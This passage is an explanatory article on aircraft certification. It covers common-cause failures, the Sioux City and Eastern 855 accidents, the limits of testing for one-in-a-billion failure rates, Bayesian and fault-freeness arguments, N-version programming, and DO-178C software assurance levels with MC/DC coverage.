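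The manufacturer must base this argument on physical reasoning that specialists find obvious, not on probability. A calculated rate of 10⁻¹² for a solid metal fitting would not qualify, because the ban exists to avoid depending on such estimates. For most structural parts inside a system, passing the fatigue standards for structure is not enough either, because those standards cover a limited set of causes and a rod in the flight controls can break for other reasons.

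The ban also has limits where a failure matters only in unusual circumstances. A single failure that becomes catastrophic in ordinary weather is generally unacceptable, but engineers don't have to consider it in combination with extremely remote conditions. Some protective equipment doesn't need a backup. For example, a single fault that disables fire suppression in a cargo compartment endangers people only if there is also a fire, so the FAA asks only that the fault meet the criteria for a major failure condition. A few failures come under other rules. Section 25.1309(b) does not apply to the loss of braking caused by a single failure in the brakes, which may double the stopping distance.

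### Why the calculation depends on independence

The ban also covers sets of failures that have not been shown to be independent, so a manufacturer cannot satisfy it by installing three copies of a part if one event could destroy all three. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when a single cause disables several supposedly independent parts.

For the invented airliner's three elevator channels, each failing at 10⁻⁴ per hour, the calculation gave 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹ per flight hour on the assumption of independence. Now suppose that 1 percent of a channel's failures come from a cause that disables the other two as well, such as a surge in a shared power supply. The rate of total loss from that cause is:

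0.01 × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁶ per flight hour

That is a thousand times the limit and 40,000 times the original result. The other 99 percent of failures add almost nothing. Extra channels do not help, because the shared cause disables them too:

| Number of channels | Loss of all channels per flight hour, if independent | Loss of all channels per flight hour, if 1% of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |
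| 2 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.05 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 10⁻⁶ |
| 4 | 1.25 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 10⁻⁶ |

The second channel still makes the loss about a hundred times less likely. The third reduces the remaining probability by about 5 percent, and the fourth makes no visible difference. The same arithmetic applies to any set of backups that share a weakness, including layered safeguards on an AI model.

The system can stay within 10⁻⁹ only if no more than one in 100,000 of a channel's failures is shared. No realistic amount of test data could establish so small a fraction. Engineers would have to observe about 300,000 failures of one channel, none of them shared, to be 95 percent confident of it. At one failure per 10,000 hours, this would take three billion flight hours, or about 900 years of flying by today's Boeing 787 fleet. Harsher laboratory conditions would produce failures faster, but only from causes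 the engineers had thought to include.

There are also many possible causes. The FAA's examples include local fires, leaking fluids, excessive voltage, loss of cooling, and a sensor that supplies data to several systems. Even a protective device can be a cause if it responds to overheating by disconnecting more than one system at once. The FAA also lists mistakes in requirements, design, manufacturing and maintenance, which could leave the same defect in every copy of a part.

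### Three analyses of independence

Since engineers cannot measure the shared fraction, they look for shared causes and design them out. The FAA describes three analyses, each for finding a different kind of connection between parts.

In a zonal safety analysis, engineers examine the airplane one physical area at a time. A fault tree may show three elevator channels as three separate boxes, even though the wires for all three run through the same bundle under the cabin floor. Engineers check what is installed close together in each zone, whether one system could interfere with another, and what a mechanic working there could damage by mistake. They also consider the decisions left to installers, such as how to route and support a cable. They look for failures that would be tolerable alone but could damage nearby equipment.

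In particular risk analysis, engineers trace what could be damaged by an event outside the system, such as a bird strike, a burst tire, lightning or a fire. For a burst tire, they would ask where the pieces could go and whether those pieces could cut all the hydraulic lines near the wheels. They also have to trace later effects, since a ruptured pipe might spray fluid onto electronics that the debris missed.

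Common mode analysis checks whether the failures whose probabilities the fault tree multiplies together are really independent. Three channels in different parts of the airplane could still contain the same type of faulty chip, follow the same mistaken specification, or depend on the same mechanic. Using different suppliers or designs can remove some of these shared weaknesses, but separately written software has proved less independent than engineers hoped.

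The three analyses end with a qualitative judgment that independence is either assured or, in the FAA's phrase, "deemed acceptable". None of them produces a probability. The figure of 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹ therefore depends on a judgment that does not appear in the calculation, and an error in that judgment can matter far more than an error in a failure rate.

### United Airlines Flight 232

On July 19, 1989, a United Airlines DC-10 with 296 people aboard was cruising over the American Midwest when the fan disk in its tail engine broke apart. Three hydraulic systems powered the flight controls, and all three had lines in the tail. The crew was still shutting down the engine when the flight engineer saw that the gauges for hydraulic pressure and fluid read zero, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *United Airlines Flight 232, McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10, Sioux Gateway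 Airport* (1990). The pilots switched on an auxiliary pump, but it had no effect.

An off-duty training pilot on board helped steer by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines. The airplane reached Sioux City, Iowa, 44 minutes after the engine failed. It touched down right wing first and broke up. The official count of 111 deaths excludes a passenger who died of injuries 31 days later.

A fatigue crack had grown from a metallurgical defect in the disk. The NTSB gave the probable cause as United's inspection and quality control procedures, which took too little account of human limitations and failed to detect the crack. It added that the spread and energy of the debris exceeded the protection built into the hydraulic systems. In *Case Study United Airlines 232*, the pilot and author James Albright disagrees about the cause. He argues that poor inspection explains the engine failure,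 but that an engine failure should not have disabled all three hydraulic systems, and he blames the FAA's approach to certification for allowing it.

Under fail-safe design, Albright has the better argument, because inspections can make a broken disk rarer but cannot be the only protection against the consequences. Inspections also continued to miss cracks. In 1996 a fan hub broke in a Delta Air Lines engine, and the NTSB found that the airline's maintenance staff had failed to detect a crack in it.

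After the Sioux City crash, McDonnell Douglas, the DC-10's manufacturer, added a shutoff valve to one of the three hydraulic systems. If that system begins to lose fluid, the valve closes off the lines in the tail and preserves enough hydraulic power for some control. The FAA made this modification mandatory and also sponsored a review of the titanium parts that rotate inside engines.

Even after the accident, the single-failure ban does not cover engine bursts. A separate rule requires manufacturers to minimize the hazard, but not to show that a burst could never be catastrophic.

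### Eastern Air Lines Flight 855

On May 5, 1983, an Eastern Air Lines Lockheed L-1011 left Miami for the Bahamas with 172 people aboard and oil leaking from all three engines. Overnight, mechanics had replaced each engine's master chip detector, a magnetic plug in the oil system that collects metal particles as a warning of internal damage. Each plug should have had two rubber O-ring seals, but none had any.

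The NTSB's *Eastern L-1011 Flight 855 Accident Report* (1984) traces the omission to two mechanics' shared belief that somebody else always fitted the new seals. One serviced the wing engines and the other the tail engine. They normally collected the plugs from a foreman's cabinet with the seals already fitted, but that night the cabinet was empty, so one of them drew three plugs from the stockroom. The packages had tags marking the parts as serviceable, and neither mechanic looked for seals, although the work card told them to fit new ones. They then turned each engine for about ten seconds to check for leaks, but Eastern later found that a leak would show only after about 20 seconds.

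The crew shut down the tail engine when its oil pressure fell, and turned back toward Miami. Soon the gauges showed no oil in any engine. The captain put the chance of all three engines running out of oil together at "one in millions", so the pilots suspected the gauges and looked for a shared cause in the instruments' electrical supply. Then both wing engines stopped. The airplane descended without power from about 13,000 feet to 4,000 feet before the crew restarted the tail engine and landed safely.

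Eastern's records show how badly an assumption of independence can mislead. The airline estimated that its mechanics had changed more than 100,000 of these plugs since October 1981, and seals had been missing in four earlier incidents. That is about 4 in 100,000. If mistakes on the three engines were independent, the chance of omitting the seals from all of them in one check would be:

(4 × 10⁻⁵)³ = 6.4 × 10⁻¹⁴

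This probability is about one in 16 trillion, yet the event happened within two years. The rate for each plug was low, but the same empty cabinet and the same habit affected all three.

A safety measure had also given mechanics more chances to make this mistake. After a series of engine failures in 1981, the engine's manufacturer recommended checking the plugs about every 25 flight hours. Eastern had been checking them about every 90 hours and switched to every 22, so its mechanics opened the oil systems about four times as often. Over 20 months, twelve incidents involving the plugs or their seals followed. Eastern and the FAA mostly treated them as errors by individual mechanics, to be handled by discipline and retraining.

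Within two weeks of the accident, Eastern changed the work card. The stockroom began supplying the seals in a separate package attached to each plug, and mechanics had to turn each engine for at least 30 seconds. The airline had no further shutdowns from this cause in the period the NTSB reviewed. In its *Safety Recommendation(s) A-84-8 and -9* (1984), the NTSB asked the FAA to give its inspectors data on failure trends and to have them report whether the fixes the FAA had ordered were working. The NTSB did not recommend separating the maintenance of one engine from that of another.

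Flight Safety Foundation's *Simultaneous Engine Maintenance Increases Operating Risks* (1999) describes a similar, later mistake on a Royal Air Force BAe 146, which leaked oil from all four engines after one untrained person had fitted the same kind of plug without seals. The article recommends servicing engines at different times or, if that is impractical, assigning different workers to them.

The FAA later adopted a version of this advice for flights far from any diversion airport. Its *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) gives missing O-rings on several engines as an example of the problem, though it does not name Eastern. Airlines may not do the same kind of work on similar critical systems during one maintenance visit if a mistake could disable them. If they cannot avoid doing so, a different technician must work on each system, or a second qualified person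 must supervise. Either way, somebody must test the systems on the ground, and in flight if the airline's program requires it.

Two mechanics working separately on Flight 855's engines made the same mistake because they shared a false belief, so using different technicians would not have been enough to protect the flight. Servicing the engines on different nights would probably have limited the damage to one engine, and a long enough leak test would have revealed the missing seals before takeoff.

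## Can testing show a failure rate of one in a billion hours?

No test of practical length can show that a system working continuously in flight has a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours. The safety assessment instead multiplies the failure rates of separate parts. But if the invented airliner's three elevator channels all run the same program, one mistake in it could make all three fail together. Multiplying the channels' failure rates wouldn't account for this, so somebody would have to measure the program's own failure rate.

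A program can have a failure rate even though it never wears out. It fails whenever it receives an input it cannot handle, but nobody knows in advance which inputs those are or when a flight will produce them. Its failures in service therefore appear random and occur at some average rate per hour.

### How long a test would take

If a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). For 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 10⁻⁹, the test has to be so long that a system exactly at the limit would get through it only 5 percent of the time:

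e^(−10⁻⁹ × T) = 0.05, so T ≈ 3 × 10⁹ hours

Showing a failure rate of one in a billion hours by testing would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years for 1,000 aircraft flying continuously. The design could not change during that time, the test flights would have to match later service, and testers would have to notice every failure. The three billion hours comes from a rule of thumb, three divided by the rate, which also applies to statistical tests of anything else that fails rarely, including an AI model.

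*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993), a paper from NASA's Langley Research Center, calculates how long testers would wait on average for a single failure. It assumes a required failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than 10⁻⁹ per hour.

| Copies on test | Average wait for one failure |
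|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

One failure is too few to judge a system reliably. To have at most a 5 percent chance of rejecting a good system and about a 1 percent chance of accepting one that is ten times worse, testers would have to wait for three failures. Even with 10,000 copies, that would take 342 years at a failure rate of 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, or about 34 years at 10⁻⁹. These systems are so expensive that a test can rarely include more than ten copies.

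Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that run slowly in service but that testers can run quickly. Each input a system handles in service is a chance to fail, so a system that handles fewer inputs takes less time to test. If testing one input takes a tenth of a second, the average wait is 1.14 million years for a system with ten inputs a second, 32 years for one with an input every hour, and 16 days for one with an input every month. Flight-control software reads its inputs ten or more times a second, and engineers can do little to slow it down, so the exception doesn't help there.

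Testing comes closer to showing the required reliability for emergency systems, because they act only when something else has gone wrong. Engineers state their reliability as a probability of failure per demand. According to *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011), 4,602 realistic test demands without a failure give 99 percent confidence in a rate below 1 in 1,000. The paper also describes Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor whose software-based protection system was originally supposed to fail on no more than 1 demand in 10,000. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure, and the regulators accepted 1 in 1,000, partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the software. Statistical testing after the reactor was licensed supported the weaker figure.

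### Why fixing faults doesn't close the gap

Testers normally repair a program when it fails, so its reliability should improve. Reliability growth models extrapolate from that improvement, and Butler and Finelli checked whether using them could shorten testing enough. They used data from an earlier experiment in which one program's chance of failing on an input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. They fitted a trend to these data and extended it to the required failure probability, about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input.

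The program would reach that level once testers had removed 23 bugs, but the 23rd would take about 340,000 years to appear. Across the six programs in the experiment, the last bug would take from 45,000 to 680,000 years to appear, assuming that the trend holds far beyond the data. Even for a system with one input a minute, tested a thousand times faster than real time, finding the last bug would take between 19 and 66 years.

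Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that testing and repair bring diminishing returns because faults that cause frequent failures show up first. Those that remain are harder to find, and fixing them improves reliability less. Between the 40th and 130th failures in tests of a command and control system, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so confidence in the final version requires another long run without failures.

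### Even odds after a clean test

Littlewood and Strigini then asked what an observer can infer about the future from a run without failures. They used Bayesian inference, in which the observer first assigns a probability to each possible failure rate (the prior) and then revises these probabilities as evidence comes in.

Their observer starts with no preference among failure rates and gives them all equal weight. After t₀ hours without a failure, high rates look less plausible, because a system with a high rate would probably have failed by then. The weight of each rate λ is now proportional to e^(−λt₀), its chance of producing such a clean run. Scaled so that the total is 1, the weights are t₀e^(−λt₀). To find the chance of surviving another t hours, the observer averages e^(−λt) over all the rates:

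∫ e^(−λt) × t₀e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has even odds of running for another 1,000, and about a 1 in 1,000 chance of running for another million. An observer would need to have seen a billion hours without failure to give even odds of a billion more.

Littlewood and Strigini concede that a prior of complete ignorance is unrealistic, since anyone testing an aircraft computer knows something about how it was built. They therefore also calculated how much confidence an observer would need before testing. In their example, a program must have a 50 percent chance of surviving a million hours, after a test of only 1,000. One prior that achieves this already gives the program a 46 percent chance before the test, so nearly all the confidence comes from what the observer believed beforehand.

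### Good process, past success and proof

A manufacturer might base such a belief on its development method. Suppose the method has produced ultra-reliable software in all n of its previous projects. An observer who starts with no opinion about its success rate should put the chance that the next project succeeds at:

(n + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

After ten successes out of ten, this probability is 11/12, so the eleventh product has a 1 in 12 chance of falling short. Reaching 99 percent takes 98 successes in a row. Even these figures are generous, because the calculation treats the projects as equivalent. Littlewood and Strigini ask whether building an automatic landing system is similar to building electronic flight controls, and point out that no measure of similarity exists. The observer would also have to know that the earlier products were ultra-reliable, which short tests could not have shown.

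Engineers can also use formal proof to show mathematically that a program matches its specification, but the proof may contain an error, in which case the program's failure rate could be anything. Better tools make such errors less likely. They help less if the proof relies on a wrong formal description of the program and its surroundings. The designer of a mechanical structure can add strength to cover whatever the model left out, but software has no comparable margin because it fails on particular combinations of events, not when a load gets too high.

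Assessors can combine all this evidence. They can use a good record as the prior when interpreting test results, which supports a stronger conclusion than the record or the test alone. However, Littlewood and Strigini did not expect "a dramatic improvement".

### Separately written programs

Hardware engineers reach very low failure rates through redundancy, and N-version programming applies the same idea to software. Separate teams write several programs from one specification, and the system takes a majority vote on their outputs. If three versions each failed independently on one input in a million, two or more would fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion.

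Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether versions fail independently. They had 27 students at two American universities write, without discussing it, the same program to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

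Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on about 1 percent of cases. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases, including two cases where eight failed. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, only about 126 such cases would be expected. The excess is about a hundred standard deviations, far too large to be due to chance.

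Some of the shared mistakes were easy to make. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically correct but can go wrong because computer arithmetic has limited precision. More than one student overlooked one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. Versions from one university shared faults with versions from the other, and the version by the most experienced real-time programmer also shared faults with others.

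Versions can fail together even if no two programmers think alike, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that 1 input in 100 is hard, and that each version has a 10 percent chance of failing on a hard input and never fails on an easy one. Each version then fails on 1 input in 1,000. If their failures were independent, two given versions would fail together on 1 input in a million. They actually fail together on 1 in 10,000, which is 100 times as often, because when one version fails, the input must be hard, and the other version then has a 10 percent chance of failing too.

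Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result came from one small application and might not extend to others, and they did not conclude that the method is useless. Littlewood and Strigini read the experiments as showing that several versions are more reliable than one, but by much less than if the versions failed independently.

Some disputed the experiment's credibility, but Butler and Finelli identified a limit on any experiment of this kind. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in 10 million hours. Testers who ran them for 100 years would probably see no joint failure. If they then assumed independence, they would calculate a joint failure rate of about 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, a thousand times too low. So although an experiment can refute independence where failures are common, it cannot confirm it where they are as rare as aviation requires.

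The other drawback, cost, has fallen. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with many versions of a program now that language models can write them cheaply. But versions written by the same model could easily share its mistakes.

### Reasoning from partial beliefs

If the result depends mostly on prior belief, the assessor must state that belief carefully, but few experts can give a probability for every possible failure rate. In conservative Bayesian inference, the expert states only one or two beliefs, and the analyst finds the prior consistent with them that gives the most pessimistic result.

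Bishop and colleagues consider an expert who is 99 percent sure that a system fails on no more than 1 demand in 2,000. In the worst case, there is a 99 percent chance that it fails exactly that often and a 1 percent chance that it fails every time. The probability of failure on the next demand is then about 1 in 95, almost all of it from the 1 percent of doubt. After only 50 demands without failure, the worst case improves to about 1 in 1,750, because a very unreliable system would probably have failed by then. No amount of further success can bring the worst-case probability below 1 in 2,000, because the expert expressed no belief about lower rates. To support 10⁻⁹ in this way, an expert would have to start with a justified belief about rates that low.

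Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, found a general solution for this type of problem and showed how much more testing a cautious assessor needs. An assessor who gives every failure probability equal weight needs 4,602 successful demands to be 99 percent sure that the next 46 will succeed. An assessor who specifies only how likely the failure probability is to lie in each of three ranges needs roughly 39,000 to 47,000, depending on where the ranges divide. With some choices of ranges, no number of later successes is enough after a single failure.

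The method also usually assumes that the tests are independent of each other, and Salako and Muhammad report that small departures from this assumption can change the result significantly. They still consider it often infeasible to demonstrate ultra-high reliability, unless the prior beliefs are strong enough to dominate the result.

### The probability of perfection

Some researchers prefer to estimate the chance that a program has no dangerous faults. Bishop and colleagues think experts would be more comfortable with this kind of claim. An engineer can argue that a program is so simple and well checked that its programmers may have got it completely right, but it is harder to argue that a program surely contains faults and will still hardly ever fail.

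Let p be the probability that the software is free of faults that could cause a catastrophe, and q its chance of failing on each flight if it is not. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, write the chance of surviving n flights as:

p + (1 − p) × (1 − q)ⁿ

The second term shrinks toward zero as flights accumulate, but the first stays the same. If p is 0.9, there is at least a 90 percent chance that the software never causes a catastrophe, however many flights the fleet makes. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) argue in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* that this alone would satisfy the rule's wording, "not anticipated to occur", so nobody would have to demonstrate 10⁻⁹. They add that people would still want protection in the remaining 10 percent of cases, where the software might fail on, say, 1 flight in 100.

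A record of safe operation can provide some of that protection. If p is 0.5 and a fleet has flown for a year without a failure, the chance of another such year is above 80 percent, even with the least favorable assumption about q. The observer with no prior beliefs could claim only 50 percent. If p is 0.9, the chance is above 95 percent. This guaranteed minimum falls toward p as the forecast extends further beyond the record.

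This is a problem at certification, when an aircraft may have made 1,000 test flights and its type may go on to make 100 million or more. Rushby and colleagues suggest that regulators in effect need confidence only in the first six months of service, when few aircraft are flying. Six months without a failure then give confidence in the next six, with a larger fleet, and so on until the type has a very long record. The researchers offer this "bootstrapping" as an explanation of how software certification already works in aviation, and propose asking certifiers whether they find it plausible. The explanation fits the way fleets grow, but it means that some of the evidence comes from early flights that carry passengers.

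Much of the recent work on these methods concerns self-driving cars. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes the same bootstrapping as a policy of staged deployment, which limits risk while evidence builds up. Evidence loses some value when conditions change. In an example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), a vehicle moves to conditions with fewer hazardous scenarios and completes 200 scenarios there without failure. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old conditions raises confidence in its safety only from 84 to 90 percent, and the benefit levels off as more are added.

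All these arguments need a credible value for p, and there is little evidence to support one. A developer can point to earlier products that never failed, but nobody can be certain that those products had no faults. Zhao (2016), in *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, considers perfection possible for "sufficiently simple software", which driving software is not. Failures of driving software have already killed people, so *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) assumes a failure rate above zero and aims for "safe enough".

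A complex system can still use the idea if a much simpler one backs it up. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) analyzes a design in which channel A does the normal work and channel B is simple enough that it may be perfect. The chance that both fail on a demand is at most the chance that A fails multiplied by the chance that B is imperfect. Multiplying is safer here than for two ordinary programs because B's perfection does not vary from one input to the next, so hard inputs cannot make it correlate with A's failures.

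A misunderstanding of the requirements could still affect both channels. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, an explanation of the method for engineers, gives an example with a probability of 1 in 1,000 for each channel, which multiplies to one in a million. It then adds 10⁻⁵ for common causes, the lowest value that the British nuclear industry accepts. The total is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, nearly all of it from common causes and far above 10⁻⁹. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) recommends a similar pairing for cars, with a conventional safety system behind the machine-learning one, but says this does not solve all the problems of ultra-high reliability.

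### The argument 20 years later

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their earlier paper and found its basic message still valid. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, so the number of test hours mattered less. More of the doubt now concerned the test equipment, including whether it detects every wrong answer. Requirements had also become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British reactor was required to fail on no more than one demand in a billion, a limit a hundred times stricter than Sizewell B's.

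They were disappointed that the industry had collected so little evidence about its own methods. For example, nobody tracked how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false. They also rejected the fixed limits, such as 10⁻⁴, that other authors had attributed to them. What a developer can demonstrate depends on the system, the available evidence and how much testing somebody will pay for.

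Littlewood and Strigini disagreed with others who had cited their work to defend certifying aircraft software without a failure rate. They argued that regulators and the public benefit from knowing when a calculation shows few grounds for confidence in a system. Authorities could then refuse to allow the system into service, accept it with limited confidence, or set a weaker requirement for its early years as an openly political decision about how much risk is acceptable.

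## What is accepted for software in place of a failure rate?

Regulators accept evidence of how carefully a manufacturer developed and checked its software. They expect more checks when a failure would have worse consequences, but none of the checks produces a probability of failure.

A program doesn't wear out as a pump does. If it does the wrong thing, the mistake was in every copy at delivery. The FAA classes such mistakes as errors, which may cause failures but do not count as failures. DO-178C, the aviation industry's software standard, states that developing a program to a given level of rigor "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software". Engineers therefore can't put the level into a fault tree as they would a pump's failure rate.

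Littlewood and Strigini accept that a program has a failure rate, but Daniels and Tudor (2022) reject that idea in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. They imagine a program that mishandles February 29. If it started running on March 1, 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without failing by the end of February 28, 2020, and failed the next day.

### Assurance levels

For a simple system, engineers may be able to find every error by testing and inspection. A complex system has too many possible states for that, so the FAA allows manufacturers to use development assurance, a set of planned checks on requirements, design and code. For software, these checks come from DO-178, which the standards organization RTCA first issued in 1982. The latest revision, DO-178C, dates from 2011. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178(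 )* (2017) recognizes DO-178C as an acceptable way to show compliance, but not the only one. EASA takes the same position and requires any alternative to ensure an equivalent level of software safety.

A program's level, from A to E, depends on the severity of the failure condition it could cause. On the invented airliner, the program that runs on all three elevator channels is level A because losing all three would be catastrophic. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) gives the number of objectives a developer must meet at each level. Its figures are for DO-178B, the 1992 version, but the 2011 revision made few changes to the core document.

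| Severity class | Permitted probability per flight hour | Software level | Objectives in DO-178B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | A | 66 |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | B | 65 |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | C | 57 |
| Minor | 10⁻³ | D | 28 |
| No safety effect | No limit | E | None |

A companion standard, DO-254, covers complex electronic hardware. Engineers design custom chips in a language much like a programming language, so a chip can contain the same kinds of mistakes as a program. A chip can also break physically, and physical failures do have a rate.

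### What level A requires

DO-178C specifies what developers must plan, document, review and test, but not how to write the program. Developers turn the aircraft system's requirements into high-level software requirements, then into low-level requirements detailed enough to program from. Reviewers compare each stage with the one before, and people outside the development team must carry out some of the checks. Developers must also be able to trace every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. Machine-learned software does not fit this scheme because its behavior comes from training data.

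The FAA delegates much of the oversight to engineers who work for the manufacturers but are approved by the FAA. Rushby acknowledges that this can look like a conflict of interest, but notes that these engineers may know the system better than an outsider would.

Testers derive their tests from the requirements. If they worked from the code, they would tend to accept whatever it produced as correct, and they couldn't tell if a programmer had forgotten a requirement. They then measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code the tests exercised. Unexercised code may point to a missing test or an undocumented requirement. It may also be code that nobody asked for, which could do something unintended in flight.

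Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001), in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, explain the three coverage criteria:

- At levels A to C, every statement in the program must run at least once.
- At levels A and B, every decision must also come out both true and false.
- At level A, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

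The level A criterion is called modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. Suppose a program raises the spoilers, panels on the wings that help an airplane stop, if the pilot has armed them and either the landing gear is compressed or the wheels are spinning. Four tests are enough:

| Test | Armed? | Gear compressed? | Wheels spinning? | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Spoilers rise |
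| 2 | No | Yes | No | Spoilers stay down |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | Spoilers stay down |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Spoilers rise |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the pilot has armed the spoilers, tests 1 and 3 only in the landing gear, and tests 3 and 4 only in the wheels. The two tests in each pair give different results, so each input affects the result. Tests 1 and 2 alone would satisfy the level B criterion, but a program that ignored the gear and the wheels and raised the spoilers in midair would also pass them.

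MC/DC still leaves four of the eight combinations untested, including the most ordinary landing, with the gear compressed and the wheels spinning. If a programmer mistakenly wrote the condition so that the spoilers rise when exactly one of those two signals is present, the program would pass all four tests and fail on that landing. Testers working from the requirements ought to try an ordinary landing anyway, but MC/DC doesn't require it.

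MC/DC stops short of testing every combination because that could take too many tests. A decision with n inputs has 2ⁿ combinations, while MC/DC generally needs at least n + 1 tests. With 36 inputs, testing all of the roughly 69 billion combinations would take 22 years at 100 tests a second, whereas MC/DC could need as few as 37 tests. Decisions this large are rare. In data reported by Hayhurst and colleagues on about 20,000 logical expressions in level A software from five airborne systems, four-fifths of the expressions had a single condition and two had 36 or more.

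### From a level to a rate

Regulators accept level A software for functions whose loss must be no more likely than 10⁻⁹ per hour, and level B software where the limit is 10⁻⁷. The main difference is that level A also requires testing to meet a coverage criterion called MC/DC. Nobody has shown that meeting this criterion makes a program a hundred times less likely to fail, or that any level corresponds to a particular failure rate.

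The little evidence there is suggests otherwise. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) cites a 2001 study by Andy German and Gavin Mooney, who compared systems certified to levels A and B and found no discernible difference in the remaining defects, many of which were serious and safety-related. In a survey the council also cites, 59 percent of respondents said MC/DC rarely revealed errors and 12 percent said it never did. Three-quarters said the time and money it required were substantial or nearly prohibitive.

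However, counting the errors found may undervalue MC/DC. Rushby points out that tests written from the requirements can reach every branch of the code only if the requirements are very detailed, so MC/DC also forces developers to write detailed requirements. It exposes unreachable code as well.

Rushby asks how more evidence that a program is correct can justify confidence in a lower failure rate. His answer uses the probability of perfection. In simplified form:

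chance of failure ≤ chance that the program is imperfect × chance that it fails if imperfect

Nuclear regulators assume that the program is imperfect, which sets the first factor to 1, and typically require enough testing to show that the second is below 1 in 1,000. Aircraft certification in effect sets the second factor to 1, so the first alone has to meet the one-in-a-billion limit. No more than about one Level A program in a billion could then contain a dangerous flaw.

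Rushby doubts that it does. Software had contributed to one accident with serious injuries and several lesser incidents, and the programs involved had flown far fewer than a billion hours. From this he estimates that recent aircraft software fails at a rate of about 10⁻⁷ per hour, or worse. He also supposes that tests of whole systems and aircraft, for which developers take no credit under DO-178B, keep the second factor below 1 in 1,000. The level A process would then account for only the rest:

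10⁻⁷ ÷ 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁴

On these figures, about one level A program in 10,000 would be imperfect. The estimate is rough, and 10⁻⁷ is not a rate of catastrophes because it includes failures that killed nobody. But it is one of the few attempts to convert a level into a number, and the result is 100,000 times weaker than the rule would need if it relied on the development process alone.

### The dispute over process

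Littlewood and Strigini objected in 1993 that certifiers of airliner software were relying on grounds other than a demonstrated failure rate to decide whether a system was good enough. They wrote that this "falls far short of providing the assurance needed".

The National Research Council explained why a good process is weak evidence of a good program. A factory can check a sample of its bolts and draw conclusions about the rest, because the same process made them all alike. But software developers rarely make the same product twice, and even the best organizations can produce a seriously flawed program. The council also worried that developers would follow DO-178B and claim dependability without direct evidence about the product. It recommended that they state exactly what the system must do or must never do, and present evidence for each claim.

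*A Direct Path to Dependable Software* (Jackson, 2009) makes the same case, but it is based on the council's study, so it is not independent support. It adds a comparison with cars. US authorities keep records of fatal road accidents, which researchers can use to relate risk to design features. The software industry has no comparable records, so nobody can check which development practices work.

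Rushby also sees risks in relying on a manufacturer's own argument instead of a general standard. Such an argument can fit the system more closely, but it can also be bad. After a British Nimrod military aircraft crashed in 2006, an independent review found that the aircraft's safety case, the argument that it was safe to fly, was worthless. A standard at least contains the accumulated experience of many engineers. Rushby would keep the standard and add an explicit explanation of why its objectives make an aircraft safe.

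### The service record

The main defense of DO-178 is that airliners with certified software have flown safely for decades. Daniels and Tudor cite nearly 30 years of experience and 27,012 commercial jets in service. They report that investigators have not attributed the loss of any airliner in passenger service to DO-178B software that failed to implement its requirements correctly.

If that many aircraft had each flown 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, they would have flown about 2.4 billion hours in total. With no such accident in that time, the rule of three would put the accident rate below about 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, with 95 percent confidence. The true total is lower, because the fleet was smaller in the 1990s and some aircraft had older software. Even so, this record is strong evidence that coding mistakes have seldom destroyed airliners.

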